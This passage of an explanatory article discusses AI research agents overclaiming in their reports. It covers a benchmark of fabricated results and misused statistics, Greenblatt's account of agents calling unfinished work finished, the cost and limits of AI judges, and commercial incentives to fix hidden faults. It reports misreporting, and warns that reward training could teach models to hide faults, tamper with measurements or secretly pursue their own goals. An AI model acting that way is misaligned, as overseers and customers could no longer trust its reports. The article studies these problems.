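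If the tags are roughly right, checking work and reporting it honestly are separate habits. Opus 5 checked its own output an average of 23.9 times per attempt, compared with 0.58 for Gemma, yet judges still tagged about a third of its assessments. Overclaiming accompanied 94% of the tags for fabricated results and 92% of those for misused statistics. Brueckner and colleagues trace several of these faults to one behaviour, "finishing the narrative regardless of whether the work finished", a description close to Greenblatt's.

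The test doesn't settle whether the problem Greenblatt described has improved. It used newer models, but its tasks were single requests from scientists, not long projects at the limit of what an agent can do.

### Whether honest reporting is cheap to train

Brueckner and colleagues argue that developers can train this kind of honesty. Rates differ widely among models of similar quality, and the two models with the lowest rates belong to the same family, so a difference in training may be responsible. They add that the signal needed to reward honest reports is easy to produce. They didn't train a model to test this, and they acknowledge that they can't trace the low rates to any particular training choice.

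Judging the models' attempts cost $997 in total, or about 62 cents per attempt for three judges, while running the models cost about $2.28 per attempt. At 62 cents each, judging 100,000 training attempts would cost about $62,000, which is little for a leading developer.

Whether the signal is good enough depends on the claim. A judge with a list of the agent's actions can confirm that the agent never ran an analysis it reported, or that a number in its answer is missing from the results file. Reports of what an agent did can thus be easy to check even when the quality of its work is hard to judge. The manager in the overnight example could learn from such a record whether the tests ran and passed, without reading the new code.

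A judge has less information for assessing other claims, such as that a method suits the data or that a finding is important, and has to form its own view of the science. The judges' scores differed by an average of 1.47 points on scientific accuracy and 1.32 on honesty, compared with 0.59 on how well the answer was communicated.

A reward based on these tags would favour whatever overclaiming the judges missed. Greenblatt noticed a mild version of this without any training. His reviewers seemed to judge a project somewhat less accurately when the agents had already used periodic reviews to decide what to work on. Training would apply far more pressure of the same kind. To check whether it had made a model more honest, developers would need judges not used in the training, preferably human experts who could spend hours on each report.

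### Which errors customers pay to remove

A developer's commercial incentive to fix a fault depends on how much harm customers trace to it, which can be much less than the harm it causes. Suppose two faults each occur in one job in 100 and cost the customer $1,000 each time. Customers trace 90% of the losses from the first fault to the AI system, but only 5% of the losses from the second. Based on the losses they know about, they would pay up to $9 per job to remove the first fault and up to 50 cents to remove the second, although removing either would save them $10. If each repair costs the developer $2 per job, only the first repair is profitable.

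When a court filing cites invented cases, an opponent or a judge exposes them, so the lawyer who signed it has a strong reason to demand a better tool. Lawyers have less reason to do so when an argument hurts the client without anyone noticing. Fabricated references in journals are as easy to expose as invented cases, but they rarely had consequences for anyone, so authors had less reason to pay for a tool that avoided them.

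Unfinished work that an agent reports as finished falls somewhere in between. The customer may discover it weeks later, when the software fails, and may or may not connect the failure with the agent's report. AI developers are themselves major customers for this kind of work, because they use agents to write code and do research. Greenblatt expects them to fix much of the problem for that reason. In an appendix on commercial incentives, he considers four ways they might do so:

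- **Better grading of commercially important tasks that are fairly easy to verify.** This might not improve work that is harder to check.
- **Concentrating on targets that a program can measure.** If agents became good enough at these, developers could make progress without solving the rest, and hard-to-check work would gain nothing.
- **Methods that help people supervise AI work.** These would help where experts mostly agree about what good work looks like, but would fall well short where they don't.
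- **Methods that make good behaviour carry over from easy tasks to hard ones.** These would probably solve most or all of the problem, unless the models were secretly pursuing goals of their own.

A developer could satisfy most customers with any of the four, but only the last would make reports on hard-to-check work generally trustworthy. Greenblatt therefore tentatively concludes that commercial incentives may help a great deal without solving the problem. Companies might also fail to fix faults that cost them money. Commercial incentives can also discourage honesty when customers like the fault, as many like flattery.

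Developers could catch more of the delayed failures by training models on real customers' projects and waiting to see how the work turned out. Greenblatt expects companies to try something like this. This training would still reward an agent whose code failed after the developer had stopped watching. He warns that models might learn to hide faults for longer or to tamper with the measurements.

Buyers can also pay an auditor to look for faults they would miss. If an audit showed the customers in the example how much the second fault cost them, they would pay up to $10 per job to avoid it, and the $2 repair would become profitable. Publishing how often research agents overclaim could have the same effect, because a laboratory choosing between two models of similar quality could pick the one that overclaims less. But an auditor can count only the faults it recognizes, and where experts disagree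 about what good work looks like, it is hard to know which auditor to hire.
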